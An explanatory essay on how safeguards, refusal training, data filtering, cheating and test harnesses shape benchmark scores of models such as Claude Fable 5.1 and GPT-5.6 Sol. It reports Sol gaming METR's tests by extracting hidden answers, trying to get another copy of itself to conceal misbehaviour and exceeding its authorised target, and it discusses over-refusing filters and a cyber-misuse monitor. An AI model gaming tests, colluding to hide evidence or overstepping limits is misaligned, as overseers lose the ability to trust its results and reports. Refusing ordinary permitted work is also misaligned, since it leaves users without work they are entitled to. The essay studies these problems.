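OpenAI Five could not play most of Dota 2's heroes because it had never practised with them. Researchers have similarly kept knowledge from language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and write answers to requests, by removing dangerous subjects from that text. A developer can also let a model acquire an ability and then stop most people from using it, as Anthropic does with some abilities of one of its models.

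### One model under two names

In September 2026, Anthropic released a model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on pre-release testing, describes them as two configurations with identical *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. Fable 5.1 is available to the public, but its safeguards block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those areas, and only vetted people and organisations can access it directly.

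Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards work in two stages. A detector monitors Fable 5.1's internal activity in every conversation and flags those that seem to involve hacking. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations and helps decide whether to block them. Neither stage changes Fable 5.1's weights. The filter also blocks some harmless work, because Anthropic chose a wide safety margin. For example, Fable 5.1 will look for security flaws in source code but not in the compiled version that a computer runs, since attackers more often need to search the compiled version.

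On most of Anthropic's own interfaces, a less capable model, called the *fallback*, answers blocked requests. In Anthropic's tests, the fallback was usually Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 for biology. Developers who build their own software on the model may get only a refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how users of the previous version, Claude Fable 5, can send a refused request to another model.

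With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 is very good at the blocked tasks. In one test, it turned known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic published no score for Fable 5.1 on its cyber tests, but reports that the filter consistently intervened in all of them and concludes that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks.

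On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 mostly scientific and engineering tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent. Each figure has a standard error of up to two points, so the gap is only about twice what one would expect from chance. But the previous versions differed in the same direction, at 45 and 42 per cent, and a cautious filter could plausibly interrupt ordinary engineering work at times.

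The company Mercor found a larger effect after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and re-released it with an additional cybersecurity filter. The model's score on Mercor's test of software work fell by about ten points to 54.8 per cent, while its results on professional-services tasks hardly changed. Mercor describes the filter as the biggest change, so other changes may have contributed. Still, the loss was confined to the kind of work the filter monitors, as one would expect if the model's abilities had stayed the same.

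### What "with fallback" means in a published score

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, gave Fable 5.1 a score of 66 on its Intelligence Index, the highest it had measured at the time. It ran the test with Anthropic's default fallback, and the fallback models wrote about 4 per cent of the output, so strictly speaking the score is for Fable 5.1 and the fallback models together.

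On other tests, the fallback models do much more. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives one set of scores that includes the fallback models' help and another that counts every task they helped with as a failure.

| Benchmark | Tasks with help from a fallback | Score including that help | Score counting those tasks as failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
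| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.90% | 10.69% |

These figures give a third score if one leaves out the tasks where a fallback helped. On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 completed 28 of the remaining 67 tasks, or about 42 per cent. The same run can therefore score 11, 23 or 42 per cent, depending on how one treats the filter.

A customer can expect a score of about 23 per cent with the fallback turned on and about 11 per cent without it. The 42 per cent comes closer to describing Fable 5.1's own skill, but the 67 tasks that the filter let through were not a random sample. They may have been easier than the rest, so we can't assume that the model would have completed 42 per cent of the others.

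Counting a task as a failure whenever the model had any help can also be too harsh. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program from a compiled copy and its documentation. In an experiment with several ways of organising the work, a fallback model took at least one turn in 72 per cent of the runs, but took less than 1 per cent of all turns. Counting all those runs as failures would discard most of what Fable 5.1 did.

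Anthropic doesn't score blocked tasks the same way on every test. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Fable 5.1 got zero for any task in which the safeguards intervened. On Toolathlon, which tests the use of office software and other tools, a fallback model finished or helped to finish 11 of the 324 attempts. The filter ended four others, which Anthropic counted as failures. Fable 5.1 scored 77.8 per cent, slightly less than the older Opus 4.8, which scored 79.9 per cent without a filter. If all four blocked attempts had succeeded, Fable 5.1 would have scored 79.0 per cent, so those four can't explain the whole difference.

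A model's apparent rank can depend heavily on how refusals are scored. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that the earlier Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent with fallback on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and ranked second. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the model's score fell to 55.56 per cent and its rank to 94th. Many of those failures were questions it never got to answer, so the lower rank does not show that 93 models knew more science.

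Blocked tasks do leave evaluators knowing less about a model. LatchBio, a company that tests models on biological data, found that Fable 5.1 answered only seven of the 100 tasks on one of its benchmarks, too few to estimate the model's skill on that benchmark. But the safeguards allowed plenty of similar work. Fable 5.1 never refused tasks about laboratory animals such as zebrafish and mice, though it often refused to interpret human genomes. When it did answer, LatchBio found that it reasoned better than Opus 5 in several respects. In one task, for example, both models noticed that some pairs of samples would distort a comparison, but only Fable 5.1 left them out.

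If a model reasons well about mouse genes but its answers about human genes are blocked, it can probably reason about human genes too. The refusals make more sense as evidence about the filter, which seems to respond to a task's subject more than to its danger. A good human expert would judge more accurately which tasks are dangerous. If we judge the model and filter together, the filter's crude distinctions count slightly against them, even though the model's own reasoning is unimpaired.

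### Refusals that come from the model's own training

A filter can block an answer that the model would have given, but developers also train models to refuse some requests. Anthropic distinguishes the two in its guide for developers. The difference affects what we can infer about a model's ability, because training a model to refuse changes its weights, whereas Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights.

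OpenAI relies on both methods. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public version reviews code for security and repairs flaws, but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a program to prove that a flaw can be exploited. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to the advanced features and warned that the safeguards might flag legitimate work.

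Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which asks a model to build attacks on known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs. The public version of Astra refuses requests like this, so the score is evidence of what Astra can do without that restriction.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports the share of advanced cybersecurity requests answered by three versions of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The ordinary version answered 1.5 per cent, and a version for approved defenders, without the outer filter, answered 2 per cent. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a separately trained model for a smaller group of users, answered 95 per cent. Removing the filter made almost no difference on these requests, which suggests that Sol refused nearly all of them because of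 its training.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber both to refuse less and to perform better on certain tasks, so some of its ability may be new. Sol might therefore have been unable to answer 95 per cent of the requests even if it had not refused any. The figures also count all responses, whether or not they were correct. Mythos 5.1 is better evidence of Fable 5.1's ability than GPT-5.6-Cyber is of Sol's, because nobody had to teach Mythos 5.1 anything that Fable 5.1 had not learned.

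A trained refusal resembles the woman's decision not to break the glass in her front door. Sol could discuss an attack in general terms and still decline to write one, so writing one is a ruled-out option. Fable 5.1 under a filter is more like a woman who would break the glass if a neighbour weren't holding her arm. Neither restriction by itself implies that the model doesn't understand.

### Whether an ability that users cannot reach still counts

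If Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, it seems natural to call them equally intelligent. A user of Fable 5.1 could reply that an ability she can never use might as well not exist. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* raises a similar concern about how much of the earlier Fable 5's capability reaches its users. Testing the model without its safeguards measures a version the public can't use, but scores obtained with the safeguards on may become outdated as soon as Anthropic adjusts the filter.

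Legg and Hutter's measure supports the user if we treat the whole product as the agent. Fable 5.1 with its filter gives different answers from Mythos 5.1, so it follows a different policy. It scores lower in any environment where a blocked answer would have earned more reward than the refusal or the fallback's answer. If the agent is only the model inside the filter, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same policy and therefore the same score. The measure can be applied to either the product or the model, but it doesn't specify which one is the agent.

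Suppose a hospital bars its best surgeon from heart operations and sends her heart patients to a less skilled colleague. She is still as skilled as she was the day before, even though her skill does those patients no good. If the hospital lifted the ban, its results would improve at once without her learning anything. A guide to hospitals should still report the results patients actually get.

The same is true of Fable 5.1. If Anthropic loosened the filter, the product's scores would rise without any change to the model's weights, and it would be strange to say that the model had become more intelligent. The user has a good complaint about performance under the conditions she faces, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the capacity.

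This answer depends on separate evidence of the capacity. Anthropic has such evidence because it ran the tests with the safeguards off, and approved users can check at least some of the results in their own work. Mythos 5.1 also powers a product that scans customers' code for security flaws, so the ability is in use. But most of the published evidence about Mythos 5.1 comes from Anthropic, which sells it.

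Bengio and colleagues' example of the locked-in patient supports the same conclusion. But it fits Fable 5.1 better than it fits a model whose restriction was trained into its weights, because that training might damage the model's ability to reason as well as its willingness to answer.

### Whether safety training makes a model reason worse

Comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 can't reveal such damage, because any safety training that went into the weights they share has affected both equally. Detecting it would require comparing the model before and after the training.

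Researchers call a loss of ability from safety training a *safety tax* or *alignment tax*. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it for *reasoning models*, language models trained to write out their working before they answer. If J<sub>0</sub> is the model's reasoning performance before safety training and J is its performance afterwards, the change is

Δ = J − J<sub>0</sub>

If Δ is negative, the tax is the size of the drop. If a model solved 80 per cent of a set of problems before the training and 74 per cent afterwards, the tax would be six percentage points. If it still solved 80 per cent or more, there would be no tax.

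Huang and colleagues named the effect in *Safety Tax* (2025). Training a language model to reason made it better at solving problems but less safe. They then trained it further on examples of safe behaviour, which restored its safety but made its reasoning worse. They used two sets of examples, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that better safety came with a larger loss of general ability.

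The survey defines the tax as something that safety training will "inevitably" cause. If that is right, Jilk's suspicion that restricting an agent makes it less intelligent has some experimental support. But the definition in *SAVeR$^2$* allows a tax of zero, and it seems that experiments, rather than a definition, should settle whether a tax always occurs.

Later work suggests that the size of the loss depends on the training method. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several attempts to reduce the loss. One study found a better balance between safety and reasoning when the reasoning in the safety examples was shorter. Another method identifies the weights that matter most for reasoning and keeps them fixed during safety training. *SAVeR$^2$* aims to make a model safer without reducing its general ability. It proposes teaching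 the model to reason about safety, selecting training problems of moderate difficulty and then rewarding answers that a program can check.

These attempts haven't shown that the tax can always be avoided. The survey reports that a slight loss remained after the earlier remedies it covers, including combining the weights of different models. But the loss varies with the choice of examples, so it probably isn't a direct result of ruling out options. Two models could learn to refuse the same requests and lose different amounts of reasoning ability.

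Reasoning training has also made models less safe, both in a study by Huang and colleagues and in another cited by the 2026 review. Heavy training on one subject, whether safety or mathematics, may therefore tend to make a model worse at others. Children who learn not to steal don't get worse at arithmetic, but a language model stores both lessons in the same weights, so a change that improves one can worsen the other.

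A model's score may also fall after safety training without an equal loss of ability. A model that has become too cautious may refuse a harmless chemistry problem and lose the mark, though it might still be able to solve it. If it tries the problem and makes a mistake it would not have made before, it is more likely to have lost some ability. Researchers can tell these cases apart by counting refusals and wrong answers separately. Even wrong answers could have a shallow cause, such as a habit of stopping too early learned from short refusals. In that case, the model might recover some of the ability by working for longer.

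### Knowledge that the model never gets

The other way to restrict a model is to leave a subject out of its training text. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biology that could help someone cause harm, then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models had little of the dangerous knowledge, and the researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities. But the models could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt.

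The usual defence of Fable 5.1, that the model has the knowledge but can't show it, fails for the filtered model. No version with the same weights would give the answers, even without a filter on its output. The restriction kept the model from learning them, just as OpenAI Five never learned to play the missing heroes.

However, most of what the models failed to learn was information. Their use of material in the prompt suggests that they could follow a biological explanation and draw conclusions from it. Dennett's distinction between ignorance and stupidity applies here. A person who has never read about a disease can't answer questions about it, but if she answers them correctly after reading a page on it, her earlier failure is no reason to think she is stupid.

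Under these definitions, leaving out knowledge reduces a model's intelligence slightly at most. Chollet's measure allows for differences in starting knowledge, so a missing subject should not lower the result by itself. By Bengio and colleagues' definition, the filtered models kept at least some of their intelligence even about the missing subject, since they could use what the prompt told them. Legg and Hutter's score would barely fall, because it gives little weight to complicated environments, and environments that require the knowledge without supplying it are complicated.

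Even retraining did not fully fix KataGo's blind spot, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models needed only the relevant text in the prompt, with no change to their weights. Judged by how they respond to a hint, the filtered models did much better, although reading a fact in a prompt is easier than grasping a new concept.

Missing knowledge can still affect what an agent thinks of doing. Suppose a laboratory uses a filtered model to check its plans for hazards. The model may overlook a danger it has never learned about. It could warn the staff but wouldn't know there was a reason to, like the doctors who didn't wash their hands. Its mistake would be as serious as theirs for the people affected, even if a paragraph of text would have prevented it.

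The defence also weakens as the gap in knowledge widens. A model that has learned ordinary biology can understand a new paragraph about a particular organism because it already has the concepts of cells and infections. A model trained on no biology would have to learn those concepts from the paragraph too, and it might fail. At some point, leaving out more facts removes the concepts needed to learn the rest, and the model loses ability in that domain.

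O'Brien and colleagues' filter stayed well short of that point, as far as their tests could show. They observed no loss in the abilities they measured, but they didn't measure every ability, and their models were small compared with leading systems. A larger model might lose less because it could work out some of the missing facts from related ones. That would be a sign of intelligence, but it would also make the filter less effective.

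## Test scores that depend on which actions are allowed

A model's test score depends on the tester's decisions as well as on the model. The tester decides which tools the model can use, how much it can remember and which ways of reaching an answer count, much as a company that filters its model decides what the public can get from it.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published three estimates of the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, although all three came from the same set of runs.

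Each is an estimate of the model's *50% time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying professionals to do it. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours, though it usually finishes them much faster.

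Sol often cheated. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task as set. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools and passes on its actions.

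| How METR treats the runs with cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

A simplified example shows why the scoring rule matters so much. One can write a curve of this kind as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert t hours, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model solves 90 per cent of one-hour tasks. On 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly in 40 per cent of its attempts, cheats in 30 per cent and fails in the rest. The curve through these two points gives a horizon of about 10 hours if cheating counts as failure, 24 hours if one discards the cheating, and 91 hours if it counts as success. The last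 two values are longer than any task in the example, so they depend on a guess about how the curve continues.

METR's real suite has the same weakness. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The two lower values also depend on METR noticing the cheating, because undetected cheating counts as success. METR believes the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of a task can change how often a model cheats.

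For these reasons, METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement. It judged from other test results and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the value of 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions in response to the review.

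### Whether a forbidden route shows intelligence

Finding a forbidden route takes some ability. The model has to consider the test itself, as well as the task, and detect that the answer is somewhere in its surroundings. Companies pay security experts to find this kind of flaw, so Sol's cheating is some evidence of intelligence.

But it is poor evidence of a 270-hour horizon. METR times people who try to do the task as set. Suppose an expert needs 20 hours for a task but could copy the hidden answer in half an hour. If a model copies the answer and this counts as success, it gets credit for a 20-hour task after doing half an hour's work of a different kind. To measure a horizon with cheating allowed, METR would also have to time people who were free to cheat.

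Counting the cheating as failure can instead make the estimate too low, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the runs avoids both errors only if those tasks were no harder for Sol than others of the same length. A model seems more likely to cheat when it is stuck. If Sol did so, discarding these runs mostly removes tasks it would have failed, which makes the estimate too high. Leaving out the tasks on which a filter interrupted Fable 5.1 raised a similar problem.

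Counting cheating as failure relies on the model to rule out an action that is still available, so the score partly reflects whether the model obeys rules. Closing the loophole and running the task again would be more informative, because the forbidden action would no longer be available. When METR (2026) revised its suite in January, it removed 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, cheating was easy or the scoring was faulty.

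Cheating could also mean that the model misunderstood the task. Like the man who proposed a helicopter for the missionaries, Sol may have thought its task was to get a high score by any means. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain everything, though. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, which suggests that Sol had some idea that people would object.

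A model that declines a forbidden route is not necessarily less intelligent. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a test of whether models facing a difficult or impossible task go beyond their authorised target. Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. Astra is much stronger than Sol on other tests, which suggests that its restraint did not come from a lack of ability.

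Still, a rate of zero doesn't show whether Astra saw the forbidden routes and rejected them or never considered them. A tester could find out by giving Astra permission to look for weaknesses in the same environment. If it found them quickly, it was probably able to find them before and had ruled them out. If it found none, its good behaviour in the first test would be weaker evidence of restraint, and the failure would count slightly against its ability.

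### What GPT-6 Astra could remember between moves

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games that come without instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan a way to win (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The games avoid language and require only basic notions that nearly everyone has, such as the idea of an object. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, tested about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve every game. Leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026.

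In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed part of this failure to the harness. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record of a game grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI changed both settings, and Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on these games. The company has an interest in higher scores, but its explanation is plausible, since a person who forgot her plan after every move would also play badly.

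The ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra in two harnesses when the model came out in September. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on non-public games. The reasoning effort setting controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
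| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both harnesses allow the same moves in each game. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses a long record instead of cutting off the beginning. With this help, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The small differences within the right-hand column mean little, because ARC Prize uses a single run for each score.

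ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the like-for-like one because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter instead measures how well a model can do with features that its own company designed for it. Sol had scored 7.8 per cent in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this score should be compared with Astra's 62.7 per cent, and admits that TNW had itself compared it with 99.9 per cent. The rise from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent is still a very large improvement.

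Comparing the models with people is less straightforward. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so in that respect the Provider Adapter is closer to their conditions. The Standard harness treats all the models alike, but it lets them keep notes, and the human testers had no scratch pad.

Both scores bear on Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. *On the Measure of Intelligence* requires a test to control for built-in knowledge and practice. A harness can break this rule if its designers build in what they know about the games. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, in a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game and zero on an unfamiliar one. Much of the skill on the familiar game had come from the people who built the harness.

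The Provider Adapter does not seem to supply knowledge of this kind, because its features manage memory in any long task and the games were not public. Astra's score on them is therefore good evidence that the model and its memory together learn such games efficiently. At maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels, so it needed less experience to win them.

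The Standard score measures how efficiently Astra learns when it loses whatever it doesn't write down. Part of the drop may come from forgetting, which is weak evidence of how well Astra reasons from what it still has. But deciding what to write down is also an intellectual skill, because it requires judging what will matter later. ARC Prize believes a future general AI should be able to solve the games under these conditions too. It does not claim that either score shows Astra is such an AI, since the games, unlike most of the world, have fixed rules and definite goals.

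### A trained system with part of its menu removed

The two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses differ in more than one way, so it is hard to say what caused the gap. *Dynamic Harness Search* (Sagar, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more controlled experiment. A small language model, called the architect, builds a new harness for each question from a menu of 40 actions. It can add agents with different roles, such as a planner or a critic, and give an agent an instruction or a tool. A larger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then plays all the agents and answers the question.

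The researchers trained the architect with the full menu, then removed parts of the menu without retraining the architect. They tested each version three times on 500 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages.

| What the architect could do | Correct answers | Loss in percentage points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything on the menu | 69.4% | |
| Only give tools | 67.9% | 1.5 (0.1 to 3.1) |
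| Only give instructions | 60.3% | 9.1 (6.4 to 12.0) |

Neither model's weights changed, so the missing actions caused the drop in scores, and neither model had become less able. Each restricted set had 16 actions, including stopping, yet one restriction lowered scores six times as much as the other. As in Legg and Hutter's measure, the effect depends on whether the tasks require the missing actions.

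The loss of 9.1 points probably overstates how much the missing actions helped. Neither restricted version could add agents, so both had only the Coder they started with. The menu's instructions for a Coder concern code and spreadsheets, which hardly help with questions about passages. On the full HotpotQA test, Gemini answered 67.9 per cent of the questions correctly with a plain prompt and no tools. That set of questions was larger, but the complete system scored about the same on both sets. The architect may therefore have lowered the score by adding useless instructions when it could have stopped. If so, an architect retrained on the smaller menu might have learned to stop, which would have made the loss smaller.

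Sagar and colleagues also report a more extreme case. On a test of editing spreadsheets, methods that answer only in text score zero because they can't produce the finished file, so the score isn't evidence about the model's understanding of spreadsheets. With tools for reading files and running code, the same Gemini model completed up to 95 per cent of the tasks.

### Intelligence as a property of an agent in its context

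One could conclude that these scores describe more than the model alone. Barack and Jaegle (2022) argue in *Extended Intelligence* that intelligence itself belongs to an agent and its context together. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, so it depends on context, because an agent's success generally changes when its context does. That context can include the agent's environment, its technology and other agents.

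They illustrate this with a battery, a wire and a bulb socket. Connected properly, these will light any working bulb that someone screws in. The battery can produce current, the wire can conduct it and the socket can pass it to a bulb. But no two of these parts can light a bulb without the third, so the disposition to light bulbs belongs only to the whole.

Something can also keep a system from showing a disposition it has. Barack and Jaegle discuss a wire that can conduct electricity but goes dead whenever someone connects it to a battery, perhaps because a second wire short-circuits it. Fable 5.1's filter works similarly, since it intervenes just when someone asks for a forbidden answer. A missing tool is more like a missing socket, because the system lacks something it needs rather than being interfered with. Astra's discarded reasoning could fit either case, depending on whether one sees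 the Standard harness as interfering with a memory or as lacking one.

Barack and Jaegle conclude that intelligence depends on context, that it concerns particular tasks, and that one can't measure different agents' intelligence on a single scale. The first conclusion is hard to accept in the case of the locked-in patient, because it implies that she lost some intelligence when she became paralysed and regained some when a nurse learned to read her eye movements.

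### Holding the tools constant

The battery example also suggests a reply. Barack and Jaegle accept that each part has dispositions of its own, so one can compare batteries by connecting each in turn to the same wire and socket. Similarly, someone comparing models should give them all the same tools. AlphaStar's speed limits served a related purpose in its games against people. And when Astra scores 62.7 per cent in a harness where Sol scores 7.8, the difference must come at least partly from the models.

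This works well only if a harness affects every model in much the same way. *Doc2Harness* (2026) describes a comparison in which changing the harness moved scores by up to 27.4 points, while changing the model moved them by up to 29.4. It also cites a study that therefore recommends reporting ability for a model and harness together. The models' order would stay the same if they all gained equally, but in *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), no harness was consistently best, and the same change could help one model and hurt another.

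*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how similarly different harnesses rank the same models, with higher values for closer agreement. The estimate was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, though the second figure is very uncertain. Because a model's rank can depend on the harness, choosing a standard harness is somewhat like choosing the reference machine in Legg and Hutter's formula, which can determine which of two agents scores higher.

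A harness can also hide the differences between models by performing too many of the steps itself. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares different ways of dividing tasks between the harness and the model. The models tied when the harness took every critical step. Differences appeared when the models did everything themselves, but a weak model could then fail either because it decided badly or because it could not copy out a set of records. Giving models the same tools makes a comparison fair, but does not ensure that it tests the intended ability.

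### What a test report has to state

If intelligence belongs to an agent in its context, a test report has to describe that context. *MedicalHarness* (2026) similarly defines an agent as a model paired with a harness. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a report should name the version of the model and the harness, and state which tools the model could use, when it could retry, when it ran out of time and what environment it worked in. Readers can then tell which system earned the score, and they should not assume that the same model will do as well as part of a different system.

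If intelligence belongs to the agent, the report also has to show that the tester kept the context constant and whether the result holds in other contexts. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends running the same models in several harnesses and reporting how much the conclusions change. Otherwise, readers can easily mistake a change of harness for progress in the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9 per cent on a set of programming tasks in one harness and 55.4 per cent in another.

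ARC Prize now partly meets both demands. It publishes the Standard and Provider Adapter results separately, labels each, and gives models no extra tools unless it says so. But it still uses only two harnesses, and only the Standard one is the same for every company.

METR's result for Sol shows that, on either view, it isn't enough to report which tools a model had, because Sol could reach the hidden answers but wasn't allowed to use them. A report on such a test also has to state what the instructions prohibited, how the testers looked for violations and how they scored any they found. If the scoring rule makes a large difference, readers need the result under each rule, as METR gave for Sol.
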